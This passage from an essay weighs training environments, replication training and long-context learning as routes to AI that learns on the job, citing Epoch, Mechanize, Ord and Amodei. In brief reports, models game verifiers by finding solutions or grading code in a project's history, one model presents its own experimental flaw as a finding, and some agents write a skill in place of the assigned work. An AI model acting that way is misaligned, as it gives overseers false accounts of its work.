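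METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that removed the effect of familiarity with one's own project by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows how much a new release can add when everyone starts with the same task, but we can't compare the figure with the 2025 result because the pilot compares two models, not AI with no AI.

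### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Like Mercor's accounting test, most tests of AI at work can't show whether an AI lacks organizational context. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a similar point about three well-known tests of digital work. The tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

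Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tried to test models on something closer to a real job by using its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new hire would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

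The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, broken down into a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automation, since models may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

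Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported average scores of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, again graded by hand. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in under a month because the company released a new model, not because the old one had learned anything at Epoch.

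We can sort the failures by whether more facts about the employer would have prevented them. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues call this a flaw in the set-up, and a competent researcher who had never heard of Epoch should have spotted it.

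*DAYJOB* (2026), a test built by Surge AI, which sells training data, includes a similar tax example. Anna, a client, had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly said that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But the break requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she would lose it around the end of August 2027 if the sale dragged on. The agent had the date she moved out but didn't mention this deadline.

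Other failures are harder to classify. Asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. House style is organizational context, and the examples gave the model plenty of it. Either the model could not infer the style from them, or the style is something designers learn by having drafts sent back. This is some evidence against Mowshowitz's suggestion that Patel could teach a model his taste by saving good examples. However, Epoch dropped a simpler chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

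Results on private software are ambiguous in the same way. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' own codebases, including billing and tax calculations, where each company has its own rules and coding conventions. The best system, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The agent can read many of those rules in the code, so we can't tell from a low score whether the agent lacked a fact, overlooked one or made an ordinary programming mistake.

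Feedback also failed to fix a weak draft in an earlier Epoch AI test. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho had a model write an article and let colleagues comment on it twice. The result still had so many problems that he would rather have started from scratch. He put the chance that AI would manage the task at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2028 or early 2029. Two rounds of comments are far less than six months with an editor, but they would have supplied many of the missing facts.

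Greenblatt's view implied that missing context would cause a growing share of failures as models improved. That may still happen, but most of the failures Epoch has described come from poor judgment. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious problem for on-the-job learning because a model that can't recognize better work will learn the wrong lessons from its own unless a person keeps correcting it.

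Patel could reply that judgment is exactly what people learn on the job. A new researcher at Epoch may not know what its editors consider an important finding either, and will learn from what they cut. Epoch holds the models to the standard it sets for its staff, many of whom have had time to learn it. To find out how much that matters, Epoch would need to give the same tasks to capable people on their first day, with one attempt and nobody to ask, as the models had. A score of 95% would mean the models' problem was general ability, while 70% would mean much of the gap was experience of Epoch.

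### What a newcomer could read

Much of what the bookkeeper knows is already in the building firm's files. The ledger shows where van repairs went last year, and old emails show that the owner asks about every large payment. A model could read all this in minutes, as Patel says, if it fits in the model's input. The files can also reveal facts that nobody has written down, such as that a supplier bills twice. Anyone who compared the invoices would find the duplicates, and a model may be more likely than a busy clerk to compare them all.

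Other knowledge stays unwritten because writing it down seems to take more effort than it is worth. The economist Eric von Hippel, whom Huckman and Pisano cite, calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move from one setting to another. The owner could explain in ten minutes why he never chases one customer in August, but he has never had a reason to. A model could get a fair amount of this knowledge in its first week by asking good questions, provided its human colleagues put up with them.

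The remaining knowledge is the kind people have only in practice. Huckman and Pisano cite research on surgical teams that work so well together that they hardly need to speak during an operation. No document contains that ability, and no single member of the team could dictate it. Office work probably involves less of this knowledge than surgery, because office workers do so much through messages and files. But a bookkeeper who can tell from the owner's voice that this is a bad day to bring up the overdraft has some of it.

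This familiarity is also mutual. The nurses know the surgeon's habits, and the owner knows which of the bookkeeper's figures he can accept without checking. A model could have complete notes on the firm and still be new to the people who work with it. Developers release new models every few months, and after each change the staff have to relearn where the model tends to go wrong.

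## Mechanize: the argument for training environments

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize in 2025. The start-up builds training environments and sells them to AI developers. Patel wants a model that learns how a firm works by working there, whereas Mechanize's founders hope for one that has practiced so much elsewhere that little at a new firm is unfamiliar. Patel criticizes this approach but stands to gain if it does well, because Mechanize lists him as an investor, along with Sholto Douglas of Anthropic.

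In a June 2025 essay, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, compared RL to language models before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Until then, developers usually pretrained a model and then trained it again for each use, such as translating or sorting reviews. GPT-3 could do many of these tasks after seeing a few examples in its context window. The founders thought RL was still at the earlier stage because developers trained models on a few kinds of task, and the models did poorly on others. They expected developers to start training models in thousands of varied environments, and those models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

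The essay says little about why variety should help. One plausible reason is that RL strengthens whatever raised the score, including tricks that work only in one place. A model that practices in a single simulated accounting office may learn that the missing receipt is always in the same folder. If it practices in a thousand offices with different folders, it scores better by learning how to search. The offices have to differ in substance, though, because a thousand copies of one template may all reward the same trick.

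### Rebuilding software as practice

Each of the thousands of environments needs a verifier, and good verifiers are expensive to write. Mechanize proposes replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification and must write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The verifier runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. For an accounting package, it could feed both versions the same invoices and payments and check that the ledgers match to the cent. The original program produces the right answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand. The founders suggested starting with small encryption tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games, which are plentiful on the internet.

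Rebuilding a program of 10,000 lines also gives a model practice in skills that other long tasks require. The model has to read instructions closely, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep going through work that might take a person a month. That practice could help with a failure in Mercor's test, where models spotted a discrepancy in the accounts but left it out of the final entry.

*Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes a public example of such a task. The model must write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that lets a computer run the handheld console's games. The console itself has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same pictures. The verifier can therefore replay recorded button presses on the model's emulator and on a trusted one, and compare every frame. CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval* lists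 results for ten models, not including the newest. GPT-5.5 leads with 53%, and two models score zero.

Models can game even a verifier this exact, sometimes by finding the solution or the grading code in a project's stored history. Epoch AI found that preventing such reward gaming requires repeatedly revising both environments and tasks, and that it is hard to produce more of them without lowering their quality.

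An independent test shows how quickly models have improved at this kind of work. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, asks models to rebuild 25 programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251, a task that Epoch believes would take a human engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Models may remember some of the originals from pretraining, but they also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized.

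We can't tell how much of this improvement came from replication training, because developers say little about what they train on. The skill also may not carry over to jobs without a specification. The owner of the building firm has no specification of his bookkeeping, and to write one he would have to find out most of what his bookkeeper knows. Mechanize's founders themselves wrote that exact copying is unusual even in software work, and that a model trained this way might still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. They described replication training as a bridge to some later method, which they did not specify.

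### Ten thousand years of practice

The founders' estimate of the practice required starts from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that went through RL on roughly 600,000 math problems. If a person needs five minutes for each, the total is

600,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years, day and night

R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ operations. The founders assumed that a run would have to be a thousand times larger for spending on RL to match what leading developers spend on pretraining. At the same amount of computation per hour of practice, such a run would use about 5,700 years of tasks. They rounded this to about 10,000 years and compared it to the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

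That comparison mixes calendar years with working years. People who write software work perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so 50 million hours of tasks would take them about 25,000 working years. A factor of four matters little in an estimate this rough. The more serious weakness is that the calculation starts from a budget. It shows how much practice a developer could use if it spent as much on RL as on pretraining and otherwise trained as DeepSeek did, but it doesn't show that models will start to generalize at that point. GPT-3's training text also represented tens of thousands of years of human writing, which is suggestive but could easily be a coincidence.

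The cost depends heavily on the length of the tasks. Fifty million hours could be 600 million five-minute problems or 300,000 month-long projects. Two months after the first essay, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task. They assumed that an attempt would take 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million, and that the model would make 64 attempts:

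0.5 million tokens × $15 per million × 64 = $480

With five training runs per task, the computing costs $2,400, and the founders argued that a developer spending that much would be foolish to skimp on the task. At $2,400 each, 300,000 long projects would cost $720 million, while 600 million short problems would cost about $1.4 trillion. Month-long projects would actually cost more, because they use more tokens and, by the founders' reasoning, deserve more careful construction. Still, the plan looks affordable only if most of the practice is on long tasks or someone finds a way to make good short ones very cheaply.

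In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought a large AI company could reasonably spend $1 billion a year on environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each. But he doubted that they would cause a sudden jump. Better environments had probably driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so he expected further improvements to continue the trend. He counted perhaps two real breaks in the trend in about twenty years, one of them the rise of pretraining. Mechanize's own account fits this fairly well. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues still described the poor quality of environments and tests as a major barrier to better models, which suggests that RL had not yet reached its GPT-3 moment.

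The approach has nevertheless attracted a lot of money. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported in August that Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. By September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), Google had completed the hiring deal and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind. Google wanted help with programming, where replication training fits best, so we can learn little from the deal about other office jobs.

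Mechanize's founders expected automation to be slow. In The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett guessed that agents capable of any computer-based job were 10 to 20 years away, and the other two founders said 20 to 30. Erdil, who is now also at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. That is later than Patel's own mid-2025 forecast, which gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by 2032. These are different milestones, but people can clearly believe in training environments without expecting automation soon.

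### Coverage and generalization

People who favor training environments make two different claims. The first, coverage, is that developers can have models practice every valuable skill before release. The second, generalization, is that enough varied practice produces an agent that can handle work it never practiced.

Mercor bought Deeptune, a maker of simulated workplaces, in July 2026. The announcement came close to claiming coverage, saying that a model can now learn "almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The requirement that tasks be clearly defined and scored excludes a lot, including the building firm's odd supplier and Patel's taste in video clips. Training environments could still cover most of the general skills in bookkeeping, in which case the model would only need to learn the local facts from the firm's files.

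Mechanize's essay relies on generalization, as does Dario Amodei's comparison of RL with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei recalled giving a model of that period a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. The model was doing crude linear regression (fitting a line to data), although it had never seen that exact problem.

Amodei says RL is now following the same path, from math contests to code to many other kinds of task. Anthropic finds that scores on a wide variety of RL tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of training, so each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of training by the same factor. He also says that practice on tasks with checkable answers already improves performance on tasks without them, which matters because much office work can't be scored by a program. He still has doubts about tasks like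 planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but he puts the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

Mechanize's founders acknowledge a gap in the comparison with GPT-2. The web already existed, and the next word on any page can be used to check a prediction. For RL, someone has to build the tasks and the verifiers. The founders ask readers to imagine having to write the whole pretraining corpus by hand, and they propose replication training as a solution. But replication training supplies variety only within software. GPT-2's training data also covered divorce, gardening and local politics, and no comparable stock of ready-made tasks exists for dealing with people.

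### How far practice carries over

Amodei's evidence comes from inside his company, and published experiments are much smaller. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B only on math, using RL for some versions and imitation of worked solutions for others. The versions trained by imitation often lost general abilities, but the RL versions generally did well on other kinds of task too, so RL on one subject doesn't have to narrow a model's abilities.

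Also in 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared how well RL training transfers among six areas. Models improved readily at math, code and science after RL in other areas. They improved much at logic puzzles, predicting what a simulated process will do, and working with tables only when trained on those tasks directly. The researchers linked the difference to pretraining data, which includes a great deal of math, code and science. If that explanation is right, practice in one area helps in another mainly when the pretraining data covers the second area widely. A bookkeeping model's pretraining data includes plenty about debits and credits, but far less about how small building firms behave when cash is short.

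The commercial results of 2026, such as *Corecraft*'s modest gains, look similar. Reific, a start-up whose environments feed live data to an agent as it works, trained an open model on them, and the share of tasks it fully solved rose from 25.6% to 39.5%, according to TrustList's *Reific* (2026). Those tasks were new to the model, though they may have been much like the ones it practiced. Its scores on general tests did not fall.

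None of these experiments used thousands of varied environments, so they can't refute Mechanize's prediction. A developer could test the prediction by removing everything related to accounting from its RL tasks, training a model on the rest, and then asking the model to close a set of books. Outsiders can't run this test on a released model because they don't know which tasks it was trained on. When a new model is suddenly good at something, they can't tell whether it was trained on that skill directly or the skill transferred from other tasks.

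In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that RL already generalizes in practice. But he added that models could become extremely good at everything people put into an environment and still face a persistent gap between simulation and reality. He considered this unlikely, though he thought it would be the best technical explanation if the world of 2036 is not full of superintelligent machines.

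### Work that nobody can replay

Patel's main objection to environments began with a puzzle about computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites. Models improved at this work much more slowly than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through or a tax form reached the authorities. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggested that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time.

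Coding has this property, because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project with one feature missing. The agents can't all practice the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would notice the bots and block them. Developers therefore build copies of popular sites, which has taken a lot of labor. Replication training can supply these copies directly, as Patel himself saw. A model that learns to code by rebuilding Slack or Gmail also produces a copy that other models can practice using.

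There is no such copy of a lawsuit or an election. To learn from a campaign the way models learn from code, an agent would have to run it thousands of times with small changes and see which changes won votes. A real election happens once and takes months, and people disagree afterward about what caused the result. Starting a business raises the same problem. The Game Boy Advance is at the opposite extreme. The console always behaves as expected, and the verifier works only because of this.

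Much of the bookkeeper's work lies somewhere in between. A developer can easily copy her employer's ledger and have the model reconcile December repeatedly, but her phone call to a customer who is 60 days late paying can't be repeated. Another model could play the customer. The bookkeeping model would then learn what works on that model, which may respond more patiently than a real customer who has unpaid bills of his own.

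This argument is strong against coverage but much weaker against generalization. Trial lawyers can't repeat their cases either. They read, argue practice cases and watch colleagues, and then cope with a trial unlike any before it. If varied practice gives a model the same ability, it won't need a thousand elections to practice on. Patel accepts that this is an open question, but he doubts that skills will transfer far enough, partly because Amodei had told him that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. He asks whether a model with endless practice in simulated offices would have given Lyndon Johnson better advice than his own about winning a Senate seat in Texas in 1948. That is a high standard for replacing office workers, since few of them could have given Johnson such advice.

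### One bit for a million words

The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether RL can teach broad skills at an acceptable cost. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information a model receives for the computing it uses. In pretraining, each token shows the model whether its prediction was right. This provides at most about 16 bits of information, and roughly 3 bits once the model has become good at predicting. In RL with a simple pass or fail, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns anything about how it did. If it passes with probability p, the result then carries

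H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information, when the model passes half the time. At a 99% pass rate it provides only about 0.08 bits, so practice becomes less informative as a model approaches the reliability that employers want. The best case is 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a hundred times less for an attempt of a million tokens, a plausible length for the longer tasks of 2025. Ord estimates that this training is, overall, between a thousand and a million times less information-efficient than pretraining.

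Mechanize's month-long projects would make this worse, since they put more work between one score and the next. Better scoring can help. A verifier for an emulator can report how many frames matched, and one for a rebuilt program can report which of 2,000 tests the program failed. Ord allows for partial credit but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are far more useful than others. Learning that the books don't balance helps a bookkeeper more than learning the exact wording of a stranger's online comment. Developers can also pay for the extra computing, as they have done.

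Ord suspects that RL teaches narrow skills deeply and adds little elsewhere, while pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had in mind. He recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but that training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Unlike today's models, those agents had no pretraining, and Huan's results suggest that RL can preserve the breadth that pretraining provides. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam. If a model does that without having practiced most of the games, Ord's suspicion will look much less plausible.

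### The developer as learner

Millidge has also compared the industry's spending on expert-written tasks to the building of expert systems in the 1980s, when programmers turned specialists' knowledge into hand-written rules. Experts now supply worked examples of their reasoning instead, and training transfers these into the model. He took the need for so much of this material as a sign that models lack whatever lets people learn, and it made him expect advanced AI slightly later. Patel has attributed a similar thought to the RL pioneer Richard Sutton.

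A good reply is that the company and its models together keep improving, even though no single model learns much after release. When a developer finds a valuable task its model can't do, it buys or builds environments for that task, includes them in the next training run, and then looks for the next gap. This process uses far more data than a brain does, but it could still automate most jobs within a decade or so. It has already been fast in mathematics, where models took a few years to learn what takes a person much of their education. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) applies the same idea on a smaller scale, with environments that target the abilities agents lack and change along with the models they train.

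The process may also speed up. If practice generalizes better as it becomes more varied, each new skill will need fewer tasks than the one before. AI can take over more of the work of building environments, too. In 2025, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's guess that models were about three years from doing this mostly on their own. He thought people took a few days to build a good new type of environment, and that models would first need to handle day-long work reliably.

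Nobody seems to have worked out what it would cost to give every job the attention that math and programming have received. Roughly, $1 billion would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each. The US government distinguishes more than 800 occupations, so dividing the environments equally would leave about 120 for each, fewer than the 160 tasks in Mercor's accounting test at its launch. Building similar environments in batches would lower the price, and many occupations share skills. But unless models generalize a good deal from their training, a company would have to spend many times $1 billion.

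A developer also has to find out what its models can't do. It can spot a weakness in handling duplicate invoices, because thousands of firms receive them and some will complain, but it won't hear about the quirks of one building firm. Even when the developer finds and fixes a weakness, the firm has to wait months for the next release, whereas a bookkeeper can do better the day after the owner corrects them.

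## Amodei's reply: six months of work in the context window

A model can also do better the day after a correction, as long as the correction is still in its context window. Dario Amodei thinks this kind of learning, over much longer inputs, may be nearly all that AI needs on the job. In the February 2026 interview, Patel asked when a model would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei replied that current methods provide broad training before release and in-context learning after it. He thought the two might be enough for his "country of geniuses in a data center", and he expected them to bring in trillions of dollars even if some gaps remained.

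Amodei said the model wouldn't need six months to become a good editor. It would go through Patel's old interviews and the record of past edits, read what viewers wrote about them, and ask Patel and his staff questions. One obstacle was that models could not yet use a computer reliably enough, but scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. Amodei guessed, at roughly even odds, that a model would match the experienced editor within one to three years.

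### Between evolution and a working life

Amodei concedes that models learn far less efficiently than people, who never see trillions of words. He suggests that the comparison is unfair because a model starts as random numbers, whereas a brain starts with structure that evolved. He therefore places pretraining and RL between human evolution and what a person learns on the spot, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, inefficient training doesn't handicap a model at work, just as the millions of years that evolution took don't handicap a new employee.

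This explains why training can be wasteful, but a model would still have to learn a great deal in its context window. The bookkeeper had to learn about the building firm's suppliers herself, because evolution gave her no knowledge of them. A model would have to learn about them in context, and Amodei himself describes in-context learning as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job.

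Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. He said that customers of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the code serves as a written memory of the project. Amodei took this as support for his own view. If a model can learn by reading the code what a new programmer needs six months to learn, it has done that learning in its context window. The disagreement is about how many jobs leave such a complete record. Bookkeeping leaves a better record than most jobs, while video editing probably leaves a worse one.

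### How much memory six months would need

Suppose the bookkeeper reads and writes 30,000 tokens on a working day, or about 22,500 words. Over six months, that comes to

125 working days × 30,000 tokens = 3.75 million tokens

A model has to store much more than the text. Each layer of the model turns every token into lists of numbers called keys and values. To produce the next token, the model compares a new list, called the query, with the stored keys, then blends the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best. Storing the keys and values in what engineers call the KV cache saves the model from recalculating them at every step.

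The 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gives for Llama 3 70B follow from the model's design. It has 80 layers, and each stores eight keys and eight values for every token, with 128 numbers in each list and two bytes per number:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes ≈ 320 KB

For 3.75 million tokens, the cache would take up about 1.2 terabytes. That would fill fifteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and leave no room for the model. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $3.85 an hour for renting one H100. At that price, the memory for a single customer would cost about $58 an hour, while a human bookkeeper earns about $24 an hour.

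Newer designs need far less memory and computation. With sparse attention, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted in 2025, the model selects a limited number of earlier entries to use for each new token. This saves computation but does not by itself shrink the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that also merges the entries of neighboring tokens. With a million tokens in context, the larger V4 model needs 10% of its predecessor's cache and 27% of its computation per new token.

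*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shrinks the cache further. Some layers reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer instead of storing their own, and each stored number takes up four bits instead of the sixteen in Llama's cache. The model also keeps more detailed entries for the most recent tokens, in a part of the cache that has a fixed size. The rest takes up 890 bytes per token. Going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context increases the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The table applies each model's figures to the bookkeeper's six months.

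| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 3.75 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | about 390 KB | about 1.5 TB |
| Llama 3 70B | 320 KB | about 1.2 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | about 13 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | about 3.3 GB |

None of these models accepts 3.75 million tokens, so the last column shows only how much memory they would need at that length. Even so, the drop from fifteen chips' worth of memory to about 4% of one chip's supports Amodei's claim that storage is an engineering problem.

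The figure of 30,000 tokens a day is less certain. It may suit a person who works with text, but an agent's record of its own work grows faster. When Belcak and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 repair open-source software, the median repair took 32,000 tokens and the longest took 200,000. An agent that made ten median repairs a day would produce 40 million tokens in six months. Video uses even more tokens. Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, puts an hour of it at about a million, so his editor's 3.75 million tokens would cover less than four hours of footage. Transcripts are much shorter, but they leave out visual details such as a speaker's gestures.

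Customers also pay each time a model rereads its context. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists prices of $1 per million tokens for cached text and $10 for new text. If Fable 5 could take in 3.75 million tokens, each step of a task, such as opening an invoice or entering a figure, would cost at least $3.75. Fifty steps would cost about as much as the bookkeeper earns in a day. Smaller caches should lower these prices, but for now the cost is a good reason not to include six months of work in the context at every step.

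### Finding facts and learning from them

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, 500,000 for several older ones and 200,000 for the rest. At the bookkeeper's rate, a million tokens covers 33 working days. Anthropic says Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. That model's window holds a million at most, so it must do part of such work from summaries or notes.

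A model may also accept a long input but use it badly. The DeepSeek-V4 researchers tested three models with a million tokens of input. On MRCR, a test of finding information in a long context, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 83.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.3. On CorpusQA, which is closer to real work with documents, they scored 71.7, 62.0 and 53.8, in the same order. DeepSeek's models retrieved information reliably up to about 128,000 tokens and less reliably beyond that.

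In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) used inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens to test 30 models on two abilities that matter more for learning a job. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes, such as which orders are still open in a simulated market. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency or taste from many examples. In one task, the model sees how an invented conference official ranked earlier papers and must rank new ones as that person would. In another, it predicts a chess player's next move from that player's past games.

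Leading models were nearly perfect at finding facts, but not at these tasks. Some lost up to 80% of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, many leading models barely beat simple guessing strategies at pattern learning. This is a serious problem for Amodei's argument, because more examples should make a pattern easier to learn. A few models improved with moderately longer inputs, but most failed to use the extra examples.

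Not all of this applies to the bookkeeper. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking, but her accounting software keeps the balances. Some of the pattern-learning tasks involve predicting markets, where there may be little pattern to find. The models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the strongest. But the bookkeeper still has to learn which payments worry the owner by reading six months of his replies, which is pattern learning that accounting software won't do for her.

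Other tests found weaknesses at shorter lengths. According to *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made the least use of evidence near the middle of their input, even at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several leading models did well on the easy questions, but all of them did far worse on the hard ones, so length was not the only cause of their errors.

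Amodei suspects that training on short inputs causes such losses, so he proposes training models on longer ones. Patel asked whether this would mean fewer training examples for the same amount of computing, but got no answer. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) offers some evidence that longer training inputs can worsen performance. It compares short- and long-context versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3, two families of fairly small models, and the long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. In a separate experiment that varied the length of training inputs, language modeling began to worsen beyond 8,000 tokens, and performance on multiple-choice questions beyond 2,000.

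Other improvements can outweigh this drawback. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts a million tokens and still beats DeepSeek's previous model on most of the company's tests. Developers have therefore shown that they can build and serve models with very long contexts, but not that a model can learn as much from six months of records as an employee learns in that time.

### Summaries, files and playbooks

Belcak and colleagues measured how working from summaries affects agents' accuracy. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, either letting the model keep the full history or making it summarize whenever the context approached a limit of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Summarizing changed scores by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points.

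In a more extreme version, the model discarded everything after each action except a written account of the state of the task. Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of a set of software repairs this way and 70.0% with the full history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. The researchers also put long documents in searchable files instead of the context window. Accuracy was at worst 0.4 points lower than with the whole input in the window, and on some tests it was 30 or 40 points higher.

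Short contexts are also cheaper, because a smaller cache lets the same chips serve more users. Generating a token on three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window.

These results support Amodei's broader claim that a model doesn't need changes to its weights, but they make his longer windows look less necessary. Six months of records can stay on a disk if the agent reliably looks up what it needs. But the tasks were separate, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can use what it learned months earlier.

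Agents rely on memory files for that. Software may load a short file of standing facts at the start of every session, while the agent searches longer files when it needs them. It can search for a word, such as a supplier's name, or software can convert each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the current question. This may find a note about duplicate invoices when the question only mentions paying twice.

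Agents can also use skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 19.1% to 33.3% in finance and economics.

Agents were much worse at writing their own skills. When three of the systems had to prepare skills before starting a task, they did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written. In other cases, the agent wrote the skill instead of doing the work, or the skill contained confidently stated mistakes. These agents had not yet done the work they were writing about, so they had no experience of it to draw on.

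In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for agents to write skills, some of which let them try a task and revise. Every method beat having no skill on average, but the best closed only about 45% of the gap between having no skill and having one written by a person. Further rounds of revision helped when a teacher who knew the human-written skill answered the agent's questions, but not when the agent had only its own judgment to go on, as we might expect from Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better work by people.

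Repeated rewriting can also destroy what an agent has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrote all its notes after every task. At the sixtieth step, the notes filled 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had achieved with no notes.

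Their alternative is a playbook, a list of separate entries that the agent edits one at a time. The same model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector looks at the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
3. The curator turns those lessons into a few new or revised entries, which ordinary software adds to the playbook.

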